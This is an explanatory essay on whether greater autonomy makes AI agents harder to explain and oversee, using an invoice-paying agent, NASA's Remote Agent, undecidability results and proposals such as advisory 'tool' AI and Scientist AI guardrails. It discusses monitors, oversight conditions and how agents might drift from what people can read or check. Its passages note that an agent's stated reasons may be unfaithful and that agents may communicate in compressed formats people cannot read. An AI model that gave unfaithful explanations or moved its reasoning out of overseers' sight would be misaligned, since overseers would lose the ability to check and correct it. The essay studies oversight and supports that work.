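# Autonomy and transparency in AI systems: does greater independence make AI harder to explain and oversee?

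## What autonomy, transparency and oversight mean

Autonomy in an AI system is how much the system does without a person's approval or direction. Transparency is how much people can know about what the system does and why. Oversight means knowing what a system is doing and being able to change or stop it in time. Discussions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by operating software tools, usually treat autonomy and transparency as opposites. The argument is that the more an agent does alone, the less anyone can explain its behaviour or step in when something goes wrong.

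Whether greater independence makes AI less transparent depends a good deal on the kind of transparency. A company can have a complete record of its software's actions without knowing why it took them, or fully understand a program but have no record of what it did. Greater independence might reduce one kind of transparency without affecting the other.

### How an AI agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model can only write on its own, so developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software that carries out some of what it writes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it run code, call outside services or send messages to other agents.

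Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a company uses an agent with a similar loop to check each supplier's invoice against the order placed and the goods received, and then pay it. The accounts manager asks the agent to process this week's invoices. The software combines her request with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as tools for opening documents, searching orders and making payments, and sends this prompt to the model. The model's reply may include some reasoning, for instance that an invoice seems to belong to an order from March, and ends with either a message to the manager or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message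 instead of a tool request.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Its trajectory is the full sequence of steps on a task, including the reasoning, the tool requests and the results. Much of the evidence about supervising agents comes from people or programs reading one or the other.

Neither is always fully readable. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message, which may exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. When the history grows too long, Codex compacts it into a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. The model's reasoning also reaches the user's machine as a short summary plus encrypted content. Although anyone can inspect Codex's software, the person running it can't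 read some of the material that shapes its next step.

A system can use a language model and tools without being an agent in the full sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. A workflow for handling invoices would always open the bill, look up the order, compare the totals, and then pay the bill or hold it. Anyone who reads its code knows the order of events before the program runs. An agent given the same task might search old emails, try a currency conversion or open the supplier's website, and nobody could tell from the code which of these it would do. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where developers cannot predict the number of steps, but warns that errors may compound. It mentions checkpoints where the agent pauses for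 a person's input, and stopping conditions such as a maximum number of rounds.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a decision for developers, separate from capability, which is how hard a task the system can complete. On this definition, an agent does not become more autonomous simply by getting better, though people often speak as if it does. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can have a lot of autonomy on simple, well-defined work.

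Agency, as distinct from autonomy, is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing and taking actions, and it depends heavily on the tools available. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. It has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

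Their scale has five levels, each named for the user's role. They illustrate it with one agent and one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and environment stay the same while the user's role changes.

| Level and user's role | Who does the work | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on request | Control everything; suggested actions wait for consent |
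| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | See all work in progress, edit it, take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes; usually no direct takeover |
| 4. Approver | The agent does everything except what it cannot resolve or must have approved | Read the plan, supply passwords, accept or reject particular actions |
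| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Read activity logs; press an emergency off-switch |

The user's control shrinks with each level down the table, but what the user can see does not shrink in the same way. An observer may have a log of every action, and so in principle as much information as a collaborator, but can do almost nothing with it except shut the agent off.

The claim that autonomy is a design decision seems right, since a developer can add a confirmation step to any agent. Users can also change how much autonomy an agent has. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic reports that users can and do switch this off. But autonomy is harder to separate from capability than this suggests. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy by running it on test tasks with no help, then adding user involvement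 until it passes. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. This procedure finds the least help an agent needs, which depends largely on how capable it is. It doesn't measure how much help the designers make the agent ask for in use, which matters more to whoever has to supervise it.

*Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a 2025 symposium at Oxford where panellists argued that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, so rigidly insisting on a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of using one. The paper records expert opinion and contains no measurements, but it explains why a company would not simply choose level 1.

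In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how strongly a system can affect its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Simulated worlds count least, settings where the system works through human intermediaries count more, and the physical world counts most. Goal complexity covers the number of subgoals and how delicately the system must balance them. Generality is the breadth of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four older systems from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

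| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same score for autonomy, but nobody would supervise them in the same way, because AlphaGo can affect nothing except a game. Giving the invoice agent access to the company's bank account would raise its efficacy without changing its autonomy. Goal complexity matters because, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it accounts for much of the difficulty of checking an agent's work. Someone can test a document summariser by comparing its summaries with human ones, but long plans with many trade-offs are harder to test this way. If the manager changes her instruction from "pay the invoices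 that match" to "time the payments so that we keep cash in hand without annoying suppliers", the agent becomes harder to check even if she still approves every payment.

The levels in the two frameworks do not line up by number. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew on both frameworks when they chose the 30 deployed products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and treated Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 as equivalent to the collaborator at level 2. The match is loose, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 describes a system that performs most tasks independently and needs input only for critical decisions, which sounds closer to the consultant or the approver. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, and explicitly attribute no independent will to the software. Everyday phrases such as "the agent chose to pay" do not imply an independent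 will either.

Direction and oversight need to be kept separate when asking whether autonomy conflicts with oversight. An agent that acts without step-by-step approval necessarily has less direction, but whether someone can still find out what it is doing and stop it in time is an open question, and the answer differs between systems. Anthropic uses oversight in this second sense when it describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two when they write that higher autonomy is possible only through a reduction in the frequency and strength of external direction or oversight. Taken literally, this makes the conflict true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Yet they also recommend continuous monitoring and override procedures for highly autonomous agents, which would make no sense if such agents were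 by definition beyond oversight.

### The parts of transparency

Interpretability is how well people can understand the internal workings that produce a system's behaviour. In a language model, these workings are an enormous number of learned numerical values, and understanding them is a research field in itself. Simon and colleagues point out that agents inherit this opacity from the models inside them. Chatbots with no autonomy are opaque for the same reason.

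Explainability is how far a person can account for a system's behaviour by reasons that make sense to them. It does not always require interpretability. Suppose the invoice agent holds back a payment and the manager wants to know why. She can change one item on the invoice at a time and run the agent again. If it pays when the bank account matches the one on file, and no other change makes a difference, she has a decent explanation without having looked inside the model. Asking the agent is quicker but riskier, because the reason it states may be sensible without being what produced the behaviour. An explanation is called faithful if it gives the reasons that did produce the behaviour, and researchers have tested the faithfulness of chains of thought at length.

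A system is traceable if someone can reconstruct what it did from its records. It can be traceable without having the other two properties, and vice versa. A log of the invoice agent's tool calls might show that it opened a file at 14:02, searched the orders twice and paid at 14:03, but not why it searched twice. A ten-line program that pays any bill under 500 euros is highly interpretable, but if it keeps no log, nobody can establish which bills it paid last Tuesday.

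A monitor is a person or program that examines an agent's actions, reasoning or internal states for signs of trouble. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a specified kind of behaviour from the evidence available, so it depends on the behaviour as well as the agent. For example, a simple program that compares invoice numbers will catch nearly every double payment from the payment list alone, but it cannot detect from the same list that the agent tends to settle one supplier's bills a week early. To catch that, a monitor would need the dates over several months, or perhaps the agent's reasoning. A system with opaque internals may therefore be highly monitorable for double payments, while a fully logged one may be poorly monitorable for favouritism if the pattern is hard to find among thousands of entries.

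Authors do not use these words uniformly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" only for presenting a system's inputs and outputs in a form people can understand, and groups explanations and log files under "system understandability". "Transparency" also often refers to what a developer publishes about a product. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. How much a company publishes about an agent does not determine whether its customers can follow the agent's individual decisions.

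### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues understand human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and propose four conditions the supervisor must meet to achieve this. They hold that each condition is necessary and that the four together are sufficient.

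- **Causal power:** the supervisor can make a real difference to the system or to its effects. A mere observer fails this condition, and so does someone with a stop button that does not work.
- **Epistemic access:** the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
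- **Self-control:** the supervisor can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the supervisor actually means to reduce the risks.

In their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They deliberately leave words like "enough" vague. A factory robot may need a stop button within arm's reach, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the committee can disregard the ranking.

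Everything in the previous section, from interpretability to log files, helps only with epistemic access. An organisation could make an agent completely transparent and still have no effective oversight if the supervisor has no working way to intervene, has too much other work, or is under pressure to approve everything. Sterz and colleagues discuss that last case as a role conflict. An accounts manager whose bonus depends on prompt payment, for example, has an incentive not to hold payments back.

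In practice, the conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings concern how people felt, not what they knew, but they suggest that taking away someone's power to act may also erode their sense of understanding the situation. The conditions have practical importance because lawmakers have begun to require effective human oversight for some AI systems, and the best-known example is the European Union's AI Act.

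### One agent, three arrangements

The invoice agent can run in at least three ways with the same model, tools and bank access. Suppose one of this week's two hundred invoices comes from a long-standing supplier and has the right amount, but the bank account differs from the one on file. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may be impersonating them.

In *proposal mode* the agent prepares each payment and waits for the manager's approval. She sees the supplier, the amount, the matching order and a line of explanation. She can stop any payment and take her time deciding, but she knows less than it seems, because she sees only what the proposal displays. If the display leaves out the account number, she will approve the suspicious payment without noticing a problem. Even if the number is there, she may well miss it after approving about 150 payments. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list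 this sort of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver's role.

In *plan mode*, the agent drafts a plan to pay every invoice that matches its order and delivery record to within one per cent, hold the rest, and list them at the end. The manager edits and approves the plan, and the agent works through the batch that afternoon. She knows the rule but sees individual cases only if she opens the log while the agent is working. She can pause or cancel the run, which stops any payments not yet made. The plan does not mention changed bank accounts, so the suspicious invoice meets its conditions and the agent pays it, unless it happens to query the new account number.

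In *overnight mode* the agent starts at midnight, and in the morning the manager finds a report that it paid 188 invoices and held twelve. If the software has stored the trajectory, she can learn far more about the suspicious payment than a one-line proposal would have told her, including when the agent read the new account number. But the money left at two o'clock, while she was asleep and could not use the agent's working stop button. She can ask the bank to recall the payment and change the instructions for the next night.

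In overnight mode the manager is an observer, except that she can revise the instructions between runs. In plan mode she is mostly a consultant, and in proposal mode an approver. The five-level scale ranks an approver's agent as more autonomous than a consultant's, yet proposal mode is the most closely supervised of the three. This is possible because the levels describe a whole task, and a designer can set a much stricter rule for the one action that matters.

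A small program could do the same at night by comparing each account number with the one on file and holding the payment until morning if they differ. The manager could then again refuse this particular payment without staying up, but the company would pay late whenever a supplier really had changed banks.

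## Is the loss of transparency unavoidable?

Some gains in oversight have drawbacks. For example, the overnight check on bank details causes late payments. Whether every gain has a drawback, and whether some losses of transparency can't be reversed with any amount of money, depends on what people mean when they say that autonomy reduces transparency.

The claim that greater autonomy makes AI less transparent can mean three things. The first is that it always does, so nobody could build a system that acts more on its own and is just as easy to understand. One counterexample would refute this. The second is that, among the systems companies actually use, the more independent ones are usually harder to follow. Establishing this would take a survey of many systems, and the cause could be something other than autonomy, such as poor record-keeping by firms in a hurry to automate. The third is that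 keeping a system transparent as its autonomy grows requires more money or staff time, or reduces speed or performance. This is the hardest to deny, but a company could still choose to accept those drawbacks and keep its system transparent.

### Trade-offs as frontiers

Economists often picture a trade-off as a frontier. A company's agent is on the frontier between autonomy and transparency if the company could not, with its present technology and budget, build one that is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Any change that makes such an agent more autonomous also makes it less transparent. If the agent falls short of the frontier, the company can improve one without harming the other, and sometimes improve both.

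Suppose the invoice agent asks the manager to approve every payment but shows her only the supplier and the amount. The company could let the agent pay small, fully matching invoices without her approval, show her the account number as well for all other payments, and keep a searchable record of every step. The agent would then do more on its own, and the manager could find out more about every payment than before.

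The same idea helps to state the claims more exactly. Let T(a, c) be the greatest transparency that anyone could achieve in a system with autonomy a on a budget of c. If the loss is strictly unavoidable, T falls as a rises, however large c is. If transparency merely costs money, T falls as a rises while c stays fixed, but a company can make up the loss by spending more. A single number for transparency is a simplification. A separate T for each part of transparency would be better, since traceability might hold steady while predictability falls.

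There is good reason to think that keeping agents transparent involves real trade-offs. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), legibility can conflict with capability, because agents may be able to plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people cannot read, and training for a particular capability can make an agent's reasoning less legible. A developer who insists on readable messages gives up any efficiency the compressed ones would have offered. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight, even where it is possible, can cost enough to defeat the purpose of using an agent. Designers who add oversight aids also have to balance the user's understanding of the system against the user's workload, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The manager can learn more about each invoice from a fuller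 display, but only if she has time to read it.

Claims about transparency are also easy to confuse with claims about risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reports an argument that risks to people increase steadily with autonomy. This could be true even if transparency stayed the same, because an agent that acts alone has more opportunities to do damage.

### A classifier and a spacecraft

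A system can be opaque without any autonomy. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) counts image classifiers among the systems with little agency, because they produce outputs without acting in the world. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine security services that use an opaque classifier to flag possible threats. The classifier flags an unarmed person for reasons that neither its users nor its developers can see. An officer looks at the footage, finds no weapon, and nothing further happens.

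Wood and Rebera then consider the same classifier inside a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, perhaps beyond the range of its operators' signals. The example supports their argument that opacity and autonomy compound each other's risks, but the classifier is no more opaque in the weapon than on the officer's desk. The risk is greater because nobody is in a position to catch its mistake.

Remote Agent, a program that NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, is close to the opposite case. It controlled the probe's ion engine, camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches for 29 hours, and for another six later that week. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, but they sent Remote Agent goals, such as running the engine for at most twelve hours, and it worked out the commands on board.

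*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three parts of Remote Agent. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands. A diagnostic program compared the sensor readings with the results the commands should have produced, and suggested repairs if they differed. All three reasoned from explicit models of how the spacecraft behaved. For example, the planner's model included the rule that the camera had to point at an asteroid to photograph it. Someone who wanted to know why the spacecraft was turning could in principle find the planned photograph in the schedule and the rule in the model.

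The software also sent a message to Earth for each significant event, including communication between its own parts. On the ground, one display showed the progress of each planned activity on a timeline, another coloured the hardware by condition, and a simple graph plotted the planner's search for a workable plan. The team also ran a copy of the planner on the ground to predict what the one on board would do.

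They needed all this shortly after the start, when the graph showed the planner searching along a different path from the one it had followed in a test the day before. The team later found that a file of target asteroids on the probe differed from the one on the test computer. Early on the second day, the software failed to turn the engine off. The messages showed that it was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan, and by late afternoon the team had identified a timing error in the executive. One process would check for new events and, if it found none, sleep until one arrived. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the process missed it. The other process was meanwhile waiting for a signal from the sleeping one, so neither could continue.

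The fault had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from JPL, the laboratory that operated the probe. The release credits the software with providing all the clues to the fault. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), written by people who worked on the software, describes a more ordinary process in which people read the messages, used manual commands to gather more information, and then found the error in the code. The records did not fully explain another fault. In the six-hour run a status message went missing, and Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the real one. Bernard and colleagues narrowed the fault down to a message that the software had either not sent or not received, but they had not found the cause when they wrote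 their report.

This case is useful mainly because the same software could run at several levels of autonomy. It could execute a traditional list of commands, carry out a plan that people had made on the ground, or plan for itself. With a list, the controllers knew every command and its time in advance. When Remote Agent planned for itself, they had to predict what it would do, and the planner's strange path showed that their predictions could be wrong even when they had an identical planner to work with. Bernard and colleagues admit that their own discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics, and that nobody yet had methods to characterise how the software would behave in novel situations. However, Remote Agent still recorded what it did and sent the record back to Earth when it planned on board.

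Remote Agent became less predictable when it planned for itself, but it did not have to become less traceable, and people could still read its models. This refutes the claim that autonomy always lowers transparency in every sense, but it doesn't show much more. The trial lasted 35 hours, its builders watched it around the clock, and most of the evidence comes from them. Engineers also had to write the models by hand for one spacecraft, whereas a modern agent relies on a language model that nobody can read in this way. Researchers disagree about whether developers could go back to readable models without losing performance.

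### The lost moment of approval

A more general argument for the loss of transparency is that more autonomous agents ask for approval less often. An overseer learns from these requests what an agent is about to do, so unless she gets the same information another way, she knows less as the agent's autonomy increases.

It is wrong to assume that only requests for approval can inform the person overseeing an AI system. A stored trajectory of the system's actions can also inform her, as in overnight mode, and the requests don't inform her if she has stopped reading them.

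But a record can't fully replace a request for approval, because the manager sees it only after the action, when it is too late to refuse. She also has to choose to open a log, whereas a request is put in front of her. The delay is serious mainly when she can't reverse the action. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that some traditional oversight tools, such as rolling a system back to an earlier state, may be impossible to use when an agent's actions are irreversible.

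Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that delegating to software differs from delegating to people because people come with an infrastructure of accountability that software lacks. This answers the objection that managers have always delegated work to people whose minds they can't inspect, without companies becoming unintelligible. A colleague who signs off on a payment can face questions and sanctions later, and colleagues work slowly enough for meetings and audits to keep up. An outsider has to deceive a person to mislead a colleague, whereas anyone who can influence the documents an agent reads may lead it astray. Colleagues also say when they are unsure, while AI systems tend to write with the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds.

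Dykstra does not claim that delegating to people is safe, and two of the four differences concern responsibility and security more than transparency. The other two do support the argument from delegation. An experienced clerk who noticed the new account number would probably have asked the manager about it, so the manager would have found out without approving every payment. An agent that never signals doubt doesn't give her that warning. If it also processes two hundred invoices in the time the clerk needed for ten, she can't make up for this by reading them all.

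Dykstra proposes accepting that people will only partly understand these systems and making that partial understanding accountable. This requires a limited scope with explicit assumptions, evidence people can inspect, someone responsible, a visible statement of what remains unknown, the ability to act on the information, and maintenance as the system changes. The proposal is untested, but the suspicious invoice illustrates how it could help. The plan to pay every matching invoice assumed that suppliers' bank details were up to date. If the company had written this assumption down, the manager would have known what to check, even without seeing the individual payments.

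### Moves that nobody can predict

Another argument is that people cannot fully predict a system more intelligent than they are. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge held that an author cannot convincingly write a character much more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar point about chess in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). If you could predict every move a stronger opponent would make, you could play those moves yourself and be at least as good, so you cannot predict them all. The same should hold for an AI system that is better than its overseers at its work, and to the extent that its overseers cannot foresee its actions, it is not transparent.

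The argument is sound for an agent's individual moves, but people can still predict its results. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky observes that someone who believes Garry Kasparov is an excellent chess player can predict that he will win without knowing which moves he will make. Similarly, the manager of a good invoice agent may not know which emails it will search, but can expect it to pay the right bills.

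This reply depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Kasparov knows this from the rules of chess, but an agent told to keep cash in hand without annoying suppliers has to balance two aims. If it has learned to give one of them too much weight, the manager will mispredict the results. She is better off with limits that hold whatever the agent is aiming at. If the payment tool accepts only accounts already on file, she can predict with confidence that no money will go anywhere else, even if the agent is better at accounting than she is. Bernard and colleagues similarly thought that people could predict Remote Agent's behaviour "within an envelope", as they do with a spacecraft's conventional fault protection.

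The more basic problem is that this argument is about capability rather than autonomy. A chess program that recommends a move for a person to play is as hard to predict as one that moves the pieces itself. If AI systems become harder to predict because they are getting better at their work, taking away their autonomy will not make them easier to predict, though it will give people a chance to see each action before it happens.

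### What no general procedure can decide

Computability theory seems to prove that the loss of transparency is unavoidable. Rice's theorem (1953) states that if some programs' behaviour has a given property and other programs' behaviour lacks it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the same kind of reasoning to the property of harming people.

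Alfonseca and colleagues start by supposing that someone has a checker that can always determine whether a program, run on a given input, would harm people. For any program T and input I, one could then write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T halts, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so anyone with the checker could find out whether any program halts on any input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as its input, and they conclude that nobody could compute whether it is safe to let one act.

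Because the theorem concerns "arbitrary" programs, it rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but someone may still be able to check a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of whether a program accepts exactly one password. This question is undecidable in general, but a programmer can settle it for a simple login program by reading the code.

Remote Agent is a more demanding example. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a NASA group checked part of the software's executive in 1997, two years before the flight. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a limited number of possible states, then ran a model checker, a tool that explores every state the model can reach. The modelling took about twelve person-weeks, and each check took at most twenty seconds.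 The group found five errors that the developers thought testing would not have uncovered. One had the same pattern as the fault that later stopped the software in space. That fault was in a different section of code, which the programmers wrote after the check. After the flight, the group took up a challenge to find the fault without help from the team that had already diagnosed it, and did so in a weekend.

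This shows that people can prove useful things about an autonomous system, but only about the parts and properties they model. Havelund and colleagues simplified the code informally and acknowledge that doing so may have left out some of its errors.

Another way to avoid the theorem's limits is to build only programs whose properties someone can prove. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose starting with a finite set of components and operations proven to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Their example is an ordinary neural network, which always finishes after a fixed amount of computation, so someone could in theory test all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. Inputs of only 100 bits would already require more than 10³⁰ tests, so Melo and colleagues prefer a filter, a second program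 that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. They concede that the hard part is writing a filter that correctly captures what people want.

A language model that writes one reply of limited length is certain to finish. That guarantee disappears if a developer makes the model more autonomous by putting it in a loop, where it keeps acting until it produces a particular output. The filter may also become inadequate, because it judges one output at a time. For example, a filter that allows any payment under 500 euros would let an agent make ten payments of 400 euros to the same fraudulent account. Melo and colleagues show that a fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee that the agent will finish. The limit on rounds in Anthropic's advice to developers has the same effect, although Anthropic recommends it for practical reasons.

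The journal version of the paper has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). But a guarantee that a program will halt only makes it possible in principle to determine whether the program behaves well. It doesn't ensure good behavior, and the check may require an impossible amount of computing.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this approach for superintelligence, arguing that restricted programs could not handle problems such as epidemics or climate change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) also attacks it in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that checking one finite machine may take an impractical amount of time and that no algorithm can provide a guarantee for every possible finite machine. If a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in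 general whether a safety property it has now will survive the next change. He argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general intelligence would itself be one and would need its own supervisor.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions are narrower than they sound for anyone supervising a particular agent. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone can verify a fixed system at a given moment. A company can therefore freeze a version of its agent, check what it can, and check again before it installs the next one. If it let the agent rewrite itself without a pause, it would lose that opportunity, and with it the possibility of proof about future behaviour. Undecidability does not prevent anyone from recording what a program did or working out afterwards why it did it. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge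 that people already run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety, but doubt that a superintelligence would deserve the same confidence.

### Advisers instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that if an AI system only gave advice, people could see its plan before anything happened. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, whereas what he called a "tool" presents that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than most people can but leaves the driving to them. Since the calculation is the same in both cases, a tool seems to be as intelligent as an agent while giving people an extra chance to understand it, so choosing an agent instead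 would mean giving up transparency.

Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a driver can judge a route at a glance because routes are simple and everyone knows what makes one bad, but a very capable system's plans might have far more consequences than anyone could read about. The system would have to choose which ones to mention, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about. Getting an AI to know that was a large part of the problem that an AI that only gives advice was supposed to avoid. A summary might make a plan look attractive while leaving out something disastrous.

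The strength of this reply depends on the plan. An accounts manager can check a list of two hundred payments, particularly if another program has already matched the account numbers. A genetic sequence for a new organism is much harder to check. But where Yudkowsky is right, his point also weakens the case that autonomy causes the loss of transparency. If nobody can understand the plan while it is still advice, little understanding is lost when an agent carries it out immediately. People do lose the chance to refuse a plan because they don't understand it, which may matter more.

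The line between advisers and agents is also not as firm as Karnofsky's description suggests. Remote Agent could act as an adviser if it made its plan on the ground, where people could inspect it before sending it to the probe. An agent can show its plan too, but it can't show a plan for events that have not happened yet. During the flight, the team simulated a failure in which the camera was stuck in the "on" position. The software made a new plan and carried on, whereas an adviser would have had to wait for an answer from Earth.

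Delays like this are why Gwern Branwen doubts that AI systems limited to giving advice will last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argues that agents will outcompete them for two reasons. Agents are better at acting because they don't have to wait for a person, which gives their owners an economic advantage. They may also become better at thinking, and so at giving advice, because they can choose which data to learn from, which tools to use and how long to spend on a problem.

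The economic half of Gwern's argument has held up well, judging by the spread of agents that write code and run for hours. But the argument is about what people will want to build. It supports the claim that autonomy tends to reduce transparency, because competition pushes companies to remove the steps at which people would have learned something. It does not show that companies couldn't keep the most important of those steps. Having a person approve three payments out of two hundred, for example, costs a company very little.

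The most ambitious recent proposal for doing without agents is "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain observed data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty, so that answers would come as probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own in the world and would take no actions. Unlike Karnofsky's adviser, which recommends the best way to reach an aim, Scientist AI is supposed to describe what is true and how likely various outcomes are, and to leave the aims to people.

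It is a research proposal, and some of the older objections apply to it. It would face the competition that Gwern describes. Someone could also easily turn it into an agent by asking which action is most likely to bring about a result, having another program carry out that action, and asking again. And a theory that explains the data well may still be too complicated for a person to follow, so the system could report its uncertainty honestly and still be hard to understand.

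Bengio and colleagues would address the problem of competition by using Scientist AI as a guardrail for the agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability was above a chosen threshold. Gumbau Mezquita's point about supervisors implies that a guardrail able to judge a very capable agent would have to be very capable as well. His theorems rule out certainty, but the guardrail would provide only estimates, so its usefulness would depend on how accurate they were in the cases that matter. For the invoice agent, a low threshold would bring back the late payments, because the company would hold many genuine invoices until the morning, while a high threshold would let some fraudulent ones be paid during the night.

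## Are better-performing models harder to explain?

Companies usually give the most independence to their most capable models. If those models are also the hardest to explain, people will notice that independent systems are opaque and may blame their independence. Suppose an accounts department replaces a rule-based program with a language model, which handles so many kinds of invoice that the manager stops approving each payment. The new system is more autonomous and harder to explain, but it would be just as hard to explain if she went back to approving every payment.

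Capability is a confound here because it influences both how autonomous a system is and how hard it is to explain. One way to separate its effect from that of autonomy is to look for both readable and opaque models among systems that only advise people and among systems that act.

| | The system advises a person | The system acts |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the model | Three rules that predict whether someone will be arrested again | A decision tree that plays the video game Pong |
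| People cannot read the model | A neural network that looks for tumours in brain scans | The neural network that the tree learned from |

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the input, with an answer at the end of each branch. The tree is readable, yet it acts as independently as the network it learned from. The tumour network only gives advice, but it is as unreadable as the Pong-playing network. Comparing only the three rules with the Pong-playing network would therefore wrongly suggest that autonomy destroys transparency.

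We can't tell from four hand-picked examples how common each combination is. If good performance nearly always required an opaque model, the readable Pong player would be a rare exception, and companies that wanted capable agents would have to accept opaque ones.

### The origins of the trade-off

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes that a particular random process produced the data and models that process. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought his profession had suffered from neglecting the algorithmic approach. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Breiman also claimed that algorithmic models must be complex to be accurate.

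*Statistical modeling*, a set of lecture slides (Christensen, 2021), goes through one of Breiman's examples, predicting who would survive. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time. The simpler model was also misleading about which variables mattered. It ranked two as the most important, but a model using only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone would survive (20.6%). The forest picked out two other variables, and with either one alone its error rose only to 14.3%.

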